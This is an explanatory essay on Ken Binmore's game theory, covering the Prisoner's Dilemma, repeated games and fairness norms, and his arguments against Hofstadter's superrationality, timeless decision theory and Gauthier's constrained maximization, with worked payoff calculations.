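# Ken Binmore's case against superrationality and one-boxing

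## Binmore's career and his account of rational cooperation

Ken Binmore (born 1940) is an English mathematician, economist and game theorist. Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. Its best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Many writers have tried to show that rational players would cooperate in this game, and Binmore regards all these attempts as fallacies. One of them is superrationality, Douglas Hofstadter's proposal that rational players should choose on the understanding that they will all reach the same answer. Binmore also denies that Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes, gives anyone a reason to choose a dominated option, meaning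 one that is worse than another whatever happens. He still thinks that most human cooperation is rational, and that it depends on people meeting again.

Binmore earned a first-class degree in mathematics and a doctorate in mathematical analysis at Imperial College London, and later held the chair of mathematics at the London School of Economics. He became interested in game theory through poker. In his short introduction to the subject, *Game Theory* (2007), he recalls that he could not believe good players should bluff as much as its founder, John von Neumann, had claimed, until he did the calculation himself and found that von Neumann was right. He moved into economics, helped found modern bargaining theory, held a post at the University of Michigan and became professor of economics at University College London, where he is now emeritus. In 2000 he led the team that designed the British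 auction of third-generation mobile phone licenses, which raised £22 billion.

His largest work is *Game Theory and the Social Contract*, published in two volumes, *Playing Fair* (1994) and *Just Playing* (1998). *Natural Justice* (2005) condenses it for readers without a mathematical background. His textbooks include *Playing for Real* (2007). *Rational Decisions* (2009) limits the standard theory of rational choice to "small worlds", where a person can consider every relevant possibility in advance.

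### The one-shot game

Binmore often replaces the usual tale of two arrested gangsters with a plainer one. Alice and Bob each have access to a pot of money. Each must independently either give the other player $2 from the pot or take $1 from it. (Binmore usually labels these strategies dove and hawk; here giving is cooperating and taking is defecting.) If both cooperate, each ends up with $2, and if both defect, each ends up with $1. If Alice defects while Bob cooperates, she has the $1 she took and the $2 he gave her, and he has nothing. Assuming for the moment that the players care only about their own money, the payoffs are these, with Alice's first:

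| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Alice gets $3 by defecting and $2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets $1 by defecting and $0 by cooperating. Defecting earns her a dollar more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and the same is true for Bob. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both players would do better if they both cooperated, because each defection earns the defector one dollar and costs the other player two.

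Binmore defends the use of Nash equilibrium with an imaginary book that gives authoritative advice on how to play every game. Suppose the book told both players of the Prisoner's Dilemma to cooperate. Each would then know that the other would cooperate, and would do better by defecting. Once everybody has read the book, its advice is good only if it forms a Nash equilibrium.

The argument so far has assumed that the players want dollars. Binmore drops that assumption by using revealed preference, the view that payoffs describe what a player would choose, not the player's feelings or motives. Alice's payoffs are found from the choices she makes, or would make, when she has no opponent. On von Neumann's scale, her worst outcome is worth 0 and her best is worth 100. She is then offered, in place of a date with Bob, a lottery ticket that yields one or the other. If she switches to the ticket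 once the chance of the best outcome reaches 75 percent, the date is worth 75 units to her. This can be measured without knowing why she wants the date. If she chooses consistently, she behaves as though she were maximizing something, which economists call utility.

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, his Keynes Lecture to the British Academy, Binmore (2007) bases the dominance argument on what a player would do on learning the opponent's choice. The 3 in the table exceeds the 2 because the player would defect on learning that the opponent had cooperated. The 1 exceeds the 0 because the player would also defect on learning that the opponent had defected. Since defection is the best reply either way, the player should defect even without knowing the opponent's choice. Only this last step goes beyond the definition of the game. It assumes that the opponent's choice does not vary with the player's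 own, which defenders of superrationality dispute.

Binmore considers two other objections. Some people doubt that a real prisoner would betray a partner who had kept silent, since Alice might be loyal to Bob or have reason to fear his friends. Binmore replies that in that case the payoff table does not describe her preferences, and she is not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the give-or-take game, for example, defecting gains Alice one dollar and costs Bob two. If she values each of his dollars at more than half of one of her own, she prefers to cooperate whatever he does. Binmore's own example is a pair of players who both want to maximize the sum of their payoffs, for whom mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium even in a one-shot game. He does not object to such people, but he thinks that how many of them there are is an empirical question that game theory cannot answer.

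The other objection is that revealed preference makes the argument a tautology, so it can have no bearing on anything real. Binmore answers that nobody would say the same of 2 + 2 = 4. This is a good reply to the charge that the argument is empty, since a conclusion that follows from definitions is still valid. But all the uncertainty now lies in whether a given situation has payoffs in this order, which can't be settled by a story about gangsters or a sum of money on a table. Binmore accepts this. He compares the supposed paradox of rational defection to the question of why strong swimmers drown with their feet in concrete, because the game leaves out the conditions that rational cooperation needs.

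### What experimental subjects do

Some critics set rationality aside and point out that real people cooperate. According to *Game Theory*, inexperienced subjects cooperate a little more than half the time, but the rate falls as they gain experience, and only about 10 percent still cooperate after ten trials or so. Since the experimenters nearly always pay in money and seldom measure utility, these results test how closely people come to behaving as if they cared only about money, and cannot test the dominance argument.

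In *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, Binmore takes the 10 percent figure from literature surveys by John Ledyard and David Sally and from a textbook by Colin Camerer. The experiments behind it are mostly public goods games, which include the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player privately decides how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter enlarges and divides among all the players, including those who paid nothing. A player who wants only money therefore contributes nothing. Students contribute on average between 40 and 60 percent of the possible total, but after playing repeatedly, against new opponents each time, about 90 percent of them free ride.

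Later work confirms the decline but disputes the reason for it. Luciano Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, reviews experiments that asked subjects how much they would contribute if they could decide after the rest of their group. More than half were willing to contribute as long as most of the others did. Around 30 percent were selfish whatever the others did, and almost nobody was unconditionally generous. If people are like this, cooperation may decay because willing contributors notice the free riders and withdraw, not because anyone learns that contributing is a mistake. This explanation also fits the "restart effect". When experimenters reshuffle the groups after cooperation has collapsed, most subjects start contributing again, as if they had forgotten what they had learned, then cut back after a few rounds. A defender of Binmore can say that these early contributions cost only a few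 cents, too little to teach anybody much.

Two other experiments in Andreozzi's review support Binmore's view. In 2016 Burton-Chellew and colleagues had some subjects play against computers that contributed at random. Many subjects still matched their contributions to the computers', which suggests that much apparent reciprocity is confusion about the game. Andreozzi and two co-authors then measured subjects' preferences in every round instead of once at the start. Most subjects were conditional cooperators in the early rounds, but by the tenth about 60 percent were purely selfish.

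That is some way below Binmore's 90 percent, but the two figures measure different things. His counts people who end up paying nothing, while the other counts people who would pay nothing even if the rest of the group paid. His figure is a fair summary of how such games end but a poor estimate of how many people have lost the willingness to cooperate. A cooperative minority of about 40 percent is large enough to matter wherever its members can find one another.

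The ultimatum game is a harder case for Binmore. One player proposes a division of a sum of money, and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Responders often reject low offers, and behavior changes little over ten or so trials. In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) points out that every possible division is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so experience gives the players little reason to change what they do. The point is correct, but a theory that allows every division does not predict which one people choose, so Binmore needs an account of social norms to do that.

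Binmore's account of rational cooperation also explains why subjects cooperate in their first Prisoner's Dilemma: they bring into the laboratory a habit that suits the games they play in everyday life. His favorite evidence comes from the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, who ran a public goods game among the Orma, an East African people. Her research assistants at once recognized it as the "harambee" game, after the local custom of collecting money for projects such as a school. The Orma contributed generously. The custom punished free riders, though her game did not, and Ensminger suggested that the resemblance had cued the behavior. Binmore sees no need to credit the Orma with a special taste for generosity, because contributing is prudent in a village where the same people meet repeatedly.

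### Repetition and the folk theorem

Repetition does not sustain cooperation if both players know when it will stop. Suppose Alice and Bob are to play every day through Saturday. On Saturday they have no later rounds to consider, so they defect. Nothing they do on Friday can then affect Saturday, so they defect on Friday as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

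The result changes if the end is open. Let each round be followed by another with probability *d*, and suppose that both players use the strategy known as GRIM: cooperate until the other player defects, and from then on defect forever. If Bob always cooperates he receives 2 in every round. Weighting each round by the chance that it takes place, his expected total is

2 + 2*d* + 2*d*² + … = 2/(1 − *d*).

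If he defects now he gets 3 at once, after which Alice defects forever and the best he can do is 1 a round. His expected total is then

3 + *d* + *d*² + … = 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperation is a best reply when 2/(1 − *d*) is at least 3 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*d*, or *d* ≥ 1/2. With a 90 percent chance of another round, cooperating is worth 20 to Bob and defecting is worth 12. With a 25 percent chance, the totals are about 2.7 and 3.3, so he should defect. Binmore keeps algebra out of *Game Theory* and compares the payoff streams 2, 2, 2, … and 3, 1, 1, …, but the threshold follows from them.

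This is consistent with the dominance argument, because defecting still gives a payoff one unit higher within a single round. But in the repeated game, Alice chooses a plan for the whole series, and her best plan depends on Bob's. She should cooperate if he plays GRIM and defect if he always defects. Permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

GRIM is only one of many strategies that can support cooperation. The general result is called the folk theorem because several game theorists arrived at it in the early 1950s and nobody knew whom to credit. If players are patient enough and likely enough to meet again, any outcome they could have agreed on with enforceable contracts can be sustained as a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player receives at least his or her minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff an opponent can force on a player who replies as well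 as possible. In the give-or-take game it is 1, since the worst Alice can do to Bob is defect, and his best reply is to defect as well. (A passage in *Game Theory* gives 0, which does not fit the table; Binmore's lecture has the correct figure.) Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so it qualifies. Binmore thinks this may be the most significant insight available to political philosophy, because it means that people can police their own agreements. For example, diamond traders in Antwerp hand over stones for inspection without a receipt, and a trader who cheats is permanently shut out of the market.

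Many readers know this idea through tit-for-tat, the strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in 1984. In a review of Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Binmore thinks tit-for-tat's reputation is much inflated. When Axelrod simulated evolution among the tournament's 63 programs, several survived, and tit-for-tat made up only a little more than a sixth of the final population. Linster later varied the starting mixture and found that tit-for-tat was the most common survivor about a quarter of the time. When Linster started with all the simplest programs, the unforgiving strategy GRIM made up more than half the final population. Binmore still credits Axelrod with showing game theorists that evolution can select among equilibria, and he accepts that it tends to select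 cooperative ones.

### Fairness and the dispute with Gintis

The folk theorem permits many outcomes besides equal cooperation. Suppose Bob cooperates in every round while Alice defects in every third. She averages about 2.33 and he averages 1.33, which is still more than his minimax payoff, so sufficiently patient players can sustain this arrangement. Alice will prefer it to equal cooperation, but Bob won't. Andreozzi concludes that every repeated game is essentially a bargaining game.

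*Natural Justice* is Binmore's account of how people settle on one equilibrium out of so many. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, Binmore (2006) summarizes his thesis that fairness norms evolved as a device for selecting one of the infinitely many efficient equilibria in the repeated "game of life" of our prehuman ancestors. An equilibrium is efficient if nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. A fairness norm works somewhat like the rule of driving on the left, which people follow because others do. On this view, fairness does not restrain self-interest from outside, because a norm that selected anything other than an equilibrium would not last.

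To explain which norms evolution produced, Binmore borrows the "original position" of the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing which place in it they will occupy. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a more recent discussion of the theory, describes people who judge something fair as implicitly working out the bargain they would strike if chance were to reassign their identities afterward. Binmore traces this to food sharing. An animal that shares when it has plenty and receives when it has none is in effect insured against hunger, and the parties to an insurance contract do not know which side of it they will be on. He cites a strong consensus among anthropologists that hunter-gatherer societies without agriculture shared food, especially meat, in a markedly egalitarian way. This is good evidence for a widespread norm of sharing, but weaker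 evidence that the norm came from such a bargain, since equal sharing could have arisen in other ways.

The economist Herbert Gintis attacks the foundation of Binmore's theory in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* (2006), arguing that the equilibria of the folk theorem lack dynamic stability in games with several players. In an equilibrium, nobody gains by deviating while everyone else conforms, but real populations never conform exactly, so the equilibrium must also survive some deviation. Gintis proposes that evolution gave people "strong reciprocity", an emotional disposition to return cooperation that does not reduce to self-interest. Such a disposition would change people's payoffs, so it does not affect the dominance argument for one-shot games, but it does challenge Binmore's claim that repetition among largely self-interested players explains human cooperation.

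Binmore replies that Gintis's standard of stability is too strict, since no single pure strategy in an indefinitely repeated game can meet it. For example, in a population where everyone plays tit-for-tat, a newcomer who always cooperates does exactly as well, so nothing drives the newcomer out. Binmore asks whether evolution is then supposed to "pack up and go home". He and the economist Larry Samuelson had argued that a population will instead drift for long periods among equilibria with equal payoffs.

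Binmore's reply shows that Gintis's test rules out too much, but drift can still undermine cooperation. As Andreozzi explains, Binmore and Samuelson found that when complexity counts against a strategy, unconditional cooperators displace tit-for-tat, and defectors then displace the cooperators. In their model, evolution favors strategies that first probe whether an opponent can be exploited and cooperate only afterward. Such strategies can sustain cooperation, but Binmore's reply to Gintis does not extend this result to large groups.

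Gintis also objected that somebody has to take on the burden of watching and punishing. Binmore thinks this burden is small where people live close together. He reports that his neighbors in a small village enjoyed keeping track of his comings and goings. Punishment usually begins with a cooler greeting and seldom has to go further, and people who treat an outcast as a friend risk becoming outcasts themselves. In the Axelrod review, he sketches a model with more than two players. Three people are alive at any time, and in each period two of them play the Prisoner's Dilemma while the third watches. If a player defects against a cooperator, their next opponent defects against them, whoever that opponent is. When one of the three dies and a stranger takes their place, the stranger's first opponent cooperates at once, because the onlooker would punish a defection.

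The model depends on the onlooker seeing what happened. Seabright (2006) argues in *The evolution of fairness norms* that Binmore's reliance on self-interest forces him to assume very dependable mutual monitoring among hunter-gatherers. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* is more optimistic, holding that reciprocity makes cooperation feasible at any social scale and leaves only the problem of selecting an equilibrium. Binmore is more guarded about large societies. He writes in *Game Theory* that people in a big city cannot detect and punish cheats often enough to deter them, and he calls the theory of cooperation under imperfect monitoring largely "terra incognita".

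## The argument that rational players must choose alike

The dominance argument assumes that Bob's choice does not vary with Alice's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, challenges this assumption in his case for superrationality, which first appeared as a *Scientific American* column in June 1983. Anatol Rapoport made much the same argument in 1966, but he did not press it strongly and later supported another solution.

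Hofstadter does not number his steps, but they come to this:

1. Every player decides by reasoning alone. Every player knows this about the others, knows that they know it, and so on.
2. The players are all in the same position, with the same options and the same payoffs.
3. If reasoning settles a question, it settles it the same way for everyone, as arithmetic does.
4. So the players will either all cooperate or all defect.
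5. Each player gets more if all cooperate than if all defect.
6. So each player should cooperate.

Hofstadter denies that the argument needs telepathy or backward causation. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If she first writes 49 and then corrects it, the boy's paper doesn't change, but she now expects a different number on it. Hofstadter thinks a player should cooperate even if the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes, because they will have reached those answers by the same reasoning the player is using now.

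He also lets the players randomize. If Alice and Bob each cooperate with probability *q* in the give-or-take game, each can expect 2*q*² + 3*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² = 1 + *q* dollars, which is highest when both are certain to cooperate. In other games a shared random rule does better than any shared action. Hofstadter imagines a group of twenty people, any of whom can win a billion dollars by sending a telegram if nobody else sends one. If all of them send one, or none do, nobody wins. If each rolls a die to send one with probability 1/20, the chance that somebody wins is about 38 percent, so each player's chance is a little under 2 percent. But a player whose roll means not sending has nothing to lose by sending anyway. Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to obey it. That may be right about what "decide" means, but it gives the player no reason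 not to send a telegram after the roll.

### The letter to twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the Prisoner's Dilemma on twenty of his friends, with *Scientific American* putting up the money. Each friend had to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and that choice served as a move against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. If *k* of the other players cooperate, cooperating earns 3*k* dollars and defecting earns 5*k* + (19 − *k*), so defecting always pays *k* + 19 dollars more.

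Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Any single cooperator would have got $39 by defecting, and any single defector would have got only $18 by cooperating.

Several defectors gave the dominance argument as their reason. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the decision, wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since his choice would not affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose tournament had made tit-for-tat famous, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played once. Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's way of thinking. He noticed he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and so expected six or seven cooperators. He then worked out his best reply and defected.

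Hofstadter complains that even the people who cooperated did it for the wrong reasons. Chris Morgan flipped a coin, the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, and Charles Brenner did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. On Binmore's view of payoffs, Dennett and Brenner were not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, because they cared about something besides the money.

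The result does not refute superrationality, because the letter told the friends only that they were all very bright. Hofstadter later wished he had added that they were all rational and should decide by reason alone. But he had picked the friends himself and thought them about equally clever, and they still split 14 to 6. Few groups of strangers are likely to come closer to meeting his first premise.

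### What if everybody did that?

Binmore thinks Immanuel Kant made the same mistake two centuries earlier. Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could will to be universal laws. In *Game Theory*, Binmore paraphrases this as the claim that it is rational to do what you wish everybody would do, which he dismisses as wishful thinking. He is amazed that nobody holds Kant to account for giving no reasons for his principle of rationality. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) finds the same idea in Spinoza, who argued that if reason recommended treachery to one man in danger of death, it would recommend it to all men. Binmore's mother used the idea too when she asked him as a child what would happen if everybody behaved as he did, and he would silently answer that he was not everybody.

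The comparison is unfair to Kant in one respect. Wishful thinking means believing something because you would like it to be true, and Kant's principle does not require any belief about what other people will do. A Kantian can cooperate while fully expecting Bob to defect. Hofstadter does predict what the other players will do, and he told his friends to maximize their own money, not the total. One of them, the mathematics writer Martin Gardner, distinguished the two ideas. He said he would cooperate, by the Kantian imperative, if he wanted to maximize his satisfaction, but would defect to maximize his money, and he defected. Kant also gives reasons for the imperative, contrary to Binmore's complaint, arguing from what he takes a free and rational will to be, though this argument does not show that cooperating will get Alice more of what she wants.

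Binmore allows that what everybody else is doing can be a very good reason for doing the same, and he suspects that this explains why so many scholars resist the standard analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A puzzle that Hofstadter got from his friend Bob Wolf is an example. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Each player does best by holding back if everyone else does, but needs to be very confident that they will. If each of the other nineteen holds back independently with probability *q*, then holding back is worth 1,000*q*¹⁹ dollars on average, which exceeds $100 only if *q* is above about 0.89. Hofstadter would hold back without hesitation, though he describes how a tiny doubt, once everyone suspects that everyone shares it, can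 grow until they all push. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, perfect confidence would not help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

### The fallacy of the twins

According to the publisher's summary of *Game Theory and the Social Contract, Volume 1* (1994), Binmore argues that much of the literature offers "a faulty analysis of an irrelevant game". In *Game Theory*, he writes more mildly of a correct analysis of the wrong game. There he calls the inference from "rational players choose alike" to "so I should cooperate" the "fallacy of the twins".

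Binmore accepts that two rational people will act alike when they face the same problem, since on his account both will defect. He objects to what Hofstadter infers from this, and his objection depends on whether the two choices could have been different.

If the two players could not choose differently, Alice would be choosing for both. The only possible outcomes would be $2 each and $1 each, so she should take the $2. Binmore accepts this reasoning for genetically identical twins, where the question is which genetically determined behavior best promotes biological fitness. But a game in which one decision fixes both moves has only one player, so it is not the Prisoner's Dilemma.

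If the choices could have been different, Alice cannot assume that Bob will do whatever she does. One of the two options is irrational, and Bob, being rational, will not choose it just because she does. If defecting is the rational choice and Alice cooperates anyway, Bob will still defect and she will get nothing.

This invalidates Hofstadter's proof, but it does not show that cooperating is irrational. To show that, Binmore still needs the dominance argument. Hofstadter accepts that argument when its assumption of independence holds, writing that anyone who feels that their decision is independent of the others' should defect.

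The comparison with arithmetic helps Binmore. The schoolgirl does not arrive at 39 by considering which answer she would like everyone to write down, and the answer would still be 39 if a sponsor promised both children a prize for writing 49. Hofstadter could reply that what a person should do, unlike the answer to a sum, depends partly on what that person stands to gain. But the dominance argument also takes gains into account, and the universality of reason cannot decide between the two arguments. Hofstadter himself calls his solution a "benign circle" and says that it holds whether the players choose C or D. He gets out of the circle by comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects, but one of those worlds is impossible if reasoning compels a single answer.

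Hofstadter also has an argument about two friends with identical taste in music. You want to hear Concert A but are curious about Concert B, so you hope your friend Jane will go to B and tell you about it. The more closely her taste matches yours, the more useful her report would be, but the less likely she is to go. Hofstadter thinks that a player who defects is similarly hoping that the other will reason differently, and that the reasons for expecting the other to be rational undermine this hope. This is a good answer to anyone who defects in the hope of exploiting a cooperator. But Alice has a reason to defect even without that hope, because she also does better by defecting if she is sure that Bob will defect.

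Binmore finds the same fallacy in an argument about voting. He imagines an American state with a million voters, where 5 percent are undecided and the polls give one candidate an expected lead of just 500 votes. Even if such a close race came round every four years, Alice's vote would change the result only once in about 8,000 years. Some people reply that she should count the votes of the 10,000 people who think as she does. Binmore answers that her staying at home would not make them stay at home too. Hofstadter points out that television networks can predict a national result from a few early returns, because similar pressures act on voters everywhere. The two observations are compatible, since Alice's decision may be a sign of what people like her are doing without changing what they do.

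### Players who usually match

Hofstadter's conclusion does not require that the players always choose alike. Suppose that Bob makes the same choice as Alice with probability *p*, whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets $2 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, an average of 2*p*. If she defects, she gets $1 with probability *p* and $3 otherwise, an average of *p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*. Cooperating has the higher average when 2*p* is greater than 3 − 2*p*, which is when *p* is above 3/4. With *p* at 0.9, cooperating averages $1.80 and defecting $1.20. With *p* at 0.6, cooperating averages $1.20 and defecting $1.80.

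It matters that *p* is the same whichever choice Alice makes. Suppose instead that 90 percent of people defect and that people's choices are unconnected. Two strangers will then match 82 percent of the time, which is more than three quarters. But Bob has a 10 percent chance of cooperating whatever Alice does, so cooperating earns her 20 cents on average and defecting earns her $1.20. More generally, let *a* be the probability that Bob cooperates if Alice does, and *b* the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2*a* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*b*, so cooperating is better only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than one half. Evidence that people tend to behave alike does not establish a gap of that size.

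Binmore answers, without discussing the size of the gap, that if Alice's and Bob's choices are correlated at all, they are not choosing independently and so are not playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. This makes independence part of the definition of the game. The October 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the simplest version by the order of the payoffs alone. It adds independence when it discusses players who randomize, where independence means that they use private devices and do not communicate. Two people who think alike could meet that condition even if each one's choice is good evidence of the other's.

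Binmore also has an argument that does not depend on what the game is called. In a correlated equilibrium, an idea from the game theorist Robert Aumann, players can base their choices on related pieces of information, such as a coin toss they both see. Suppose Bob cooperates on heads and defects on tails. Whichever way the coin falls, Alice then knows what he will do and gets a dollar more by defecting. If both followed the coin, their choices would always match, but either would do better by always defecting. Cooperating is strictly dominated whatever else Alice learns.

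This deals with any correlation that comes from something Alice can observe before she chooses. Once she has seen the coin, her own choice is no further evidence about Bob's. Hofstadter's case is harder because the common factor is the reasoning itself, and Alice doesn't know its conclusion until she has finished it.

So Binmore's definition does not settle what Alice should do against someone who would match her 90 percent of the time whichever way she chose. She should cooperate if she goes by the average payoff she can expect given each choice, but defect if she goes by what her choice can cause, since she can no longer affect Bob's decision and defecting earns a dollar more either way. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem. The definition does prevent anyone from concluding that rational strangers should cooperate just because two copies should. Most strangers have little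 reason to think that their choices are connected, but there are exceptions. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) observe that applications of game theory often neglect what real players know about each other, and they study an extreme case in which the players are programs that can read each other's code.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Superrationality found a sympathetic audience on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. After gwern shared Hofstadter's essays there in *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012), Alex Flint called the first of them by far the best introduction he had read to the kind of reasoning behind timeless decision theory. Timeless decision theory is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an agent should choose as though it were determining the result of a line of reasoning that others may share. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the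 Prisoner's Dilemma*, a primer on the forum for readers who learned traditional game theory, argues for the conclusion stated in its title.

Some LessWrong members side with Binmore, and a few mention him by name. In April 2010, a self-described big fan of Binmore quoted his remark in *Rational Decisions* that giving up game theory for "some notion of collective rationality" makes no more sense than giving up arithmetic because a few loaves and fish won't feed a multitude. The commenter complained that people on LessWrong took it for granted that future superintelligent AIs should cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then set out to build a theory that would give them the answer they liked. Another member asked whether "should" here meant only that people wanted this outcome, and the commenter said yes. The complaint is similar to Binmore's rule that preferences must never influence beliefs.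 It is a reason to check the theory carefully, but a theory built in the hope of a certain result can still be correct.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* suspected that the view Yudkowsky was attacking was a straw man. Another commenter referred the first to the opening chapter of Binmore's *Playing for Real* for an example of someone who really holds it.

In a later discussion on the forum, a commenter raises an objection that more closely parallels Binmore's account of the fallacy of the twins, without mentioning him. The commenter accuses Hofstadter of using "rational" in two senses. Hofstadter first takes it to mean that rational players give the same answer, which rules out the outcomes where one cooperates and the other defects. He then takes it to mean that they avoid the worse of the remaining options, which rules out mutual defection. According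 to the commenter, if Hofstadter had eliminated dominated options first, only mutual defection would have been left, and the players would still have given the same answer. The commenter adds that if the moves must match, two of the four entries in the payoff table disappear and the game is no longer a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

Someone replied that a player can have exactly the preferences in the table and still cooperate, because the opponent's reasoning is logically related to the player's own. That seems right. The table shows what Alice would do if she learned Bob's choice, so her preferences can fit it even if she cooperates without knowing his choice. Binmore's objection is then to how she reasons from those preferences. Another participant asked whether the disagreement was mostly about how to use the words "Prisoner's Dilemma", and the critic largely agreed that it was.

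One defender of the idea conceded that Hofstadter's version fails, because describing two players as "smart" is too vague to guarantee that they will think alike, but saw timeless decision theory as an attempt to justify the idea better. In another exchange, a participant accepted that two agents using the theory would cooperate in a perfectly symmetric game, but called this "basically good old superrationality" and doubted that it would carry over to agents who were not exactly alike.

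## Readable intentions and Newcomb's problem

Players who reason differently could still match their choices if each could tell what the other intended. The philosopher David Gauthier used this possibility to defend cooperation in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compares two kinds of people. Straightforward maximizers take whichever option benefits them most, given what they expect others to do. Constrained maximizers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit them more, and defect against everyone else. In the give-or-take game, two constrained maximizers who recognize each other get $2 each, while a straightforward maximizer whom others recognize gets $1. Gauthier concludes that people are better off being constrained maximizers, and that an action is rational if it follows from a disposition that makes the person who has it better off.

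Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that they can read each other's intentions but not perfectly, and he works out how well they must do so for constraint to pay. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*; otherwise they both defect. When one of them meets a straightforward maximizer, he wrongly cooperates with probability *q*. With the give-or-take payoffs, a constrained maximizer averages 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* dollars and a straightforward maximizer averages 1 + 2*rq*. Constraint pays better if *p*/*q* is greater than 1 + 1/*r*. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they must be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as to wrongly cooperate with a straightforward maximizer. If only a tenth are, they must be more than eleven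 times as likely.

Binmore calls arguments of this kind the "transparent disposition fallacy". In *Game Theory*, he says they depend on two doubtful propositions. One is that rational people have the willpower to commit themselves in advance to playing a game in a certain way. The other is that people can read each other's body language well enough to know when such a commitment is genuine. If both were true, he says, rationality would be a defense against drug addiction, actors would be out of a job and nobody could play poker.

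These examples count against perfect transparency, which Gauthier does not need. But his own condition is hard to meet where constrained maximizers are rare, and people who can pass for constrained maximizers have a reason to get better at it.

### The Film Star Game

Binmore also argues that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would not be rational even if both propositions were true. He imagines that Alice and Bob can each adopt one of two dispositions, which the other can see. JOHN, named after John Wayne's performance as Genghis Khan, always defects. CLINT, named after Clint Eastwood's character in the spaghetti westerns, cooperates if the other player is also a CLINT and otherwise defects. Choosing between these dispositions is itself a game, which Binmore calls the Film Star Game:

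| | Bob is CLINT | Bob is JOHN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice is CLINT** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice is JOHN** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

CLINT earns a dollar more than JOHN against a CLINT and the same against a JOHN, so it is weakly dominant. If both players choose it, they are in a Nash equilibrium and they cooperate. (Two JOHNs are also in equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone.) Binmore accepts all this, but he thinks it shows only that CLINT is the rational choice in the Film Star Game. By the time the players reach the Prisoner's Dilemma, their commitments have already fixed their moves.

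The result also depends on there being no third disposition. Suppose Alice could be an actor, who looks exactly like a CLINT but always defects. An actor gets $3 against a CLINT and $1 against a JOHN or another actor. A CLINT gets $2 against another CLINT, $1 against a JOHN and nothing against an actor. Acting is therefore better than being a CLINT against a CLINT or an actor, and no worse against a JOHN, which brings back the problem that commitment was supposed to solve.

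Gauthier's later reply, in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), does not rely on people's intentions being easy to read. Gauthier agrees with Binmore that defecting maximizes a player's expected utility whatever the other player does. But he rejects Binmore's inference that defecting is therefore rational, because both players would expect more utility if they both cooperated. In his later work, he argues that rational action should sometimes aim at an efficient, or Pareto-optimal, outcome.

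Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. But the outcome in which Alice defects and Bob cooperates is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped Bob would make Alice worse off. Pareto-optimality alone therefore gives Alice no reason to cooperate with a cooperator. Gauthier needs a further principle about fair shares, and Binmore can ask why a player who wants only her own payoff should accept it.

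Revealed preference creates another difficulty. If Alice is a constrained maximizer, she would cooperate even after learning that Bob had cooperated. So either her payoffs are not those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, or payoffs measure something other than what she would choose. Gauthier has to say the latter, and much of his disagreement with Binmore is about what utility is.

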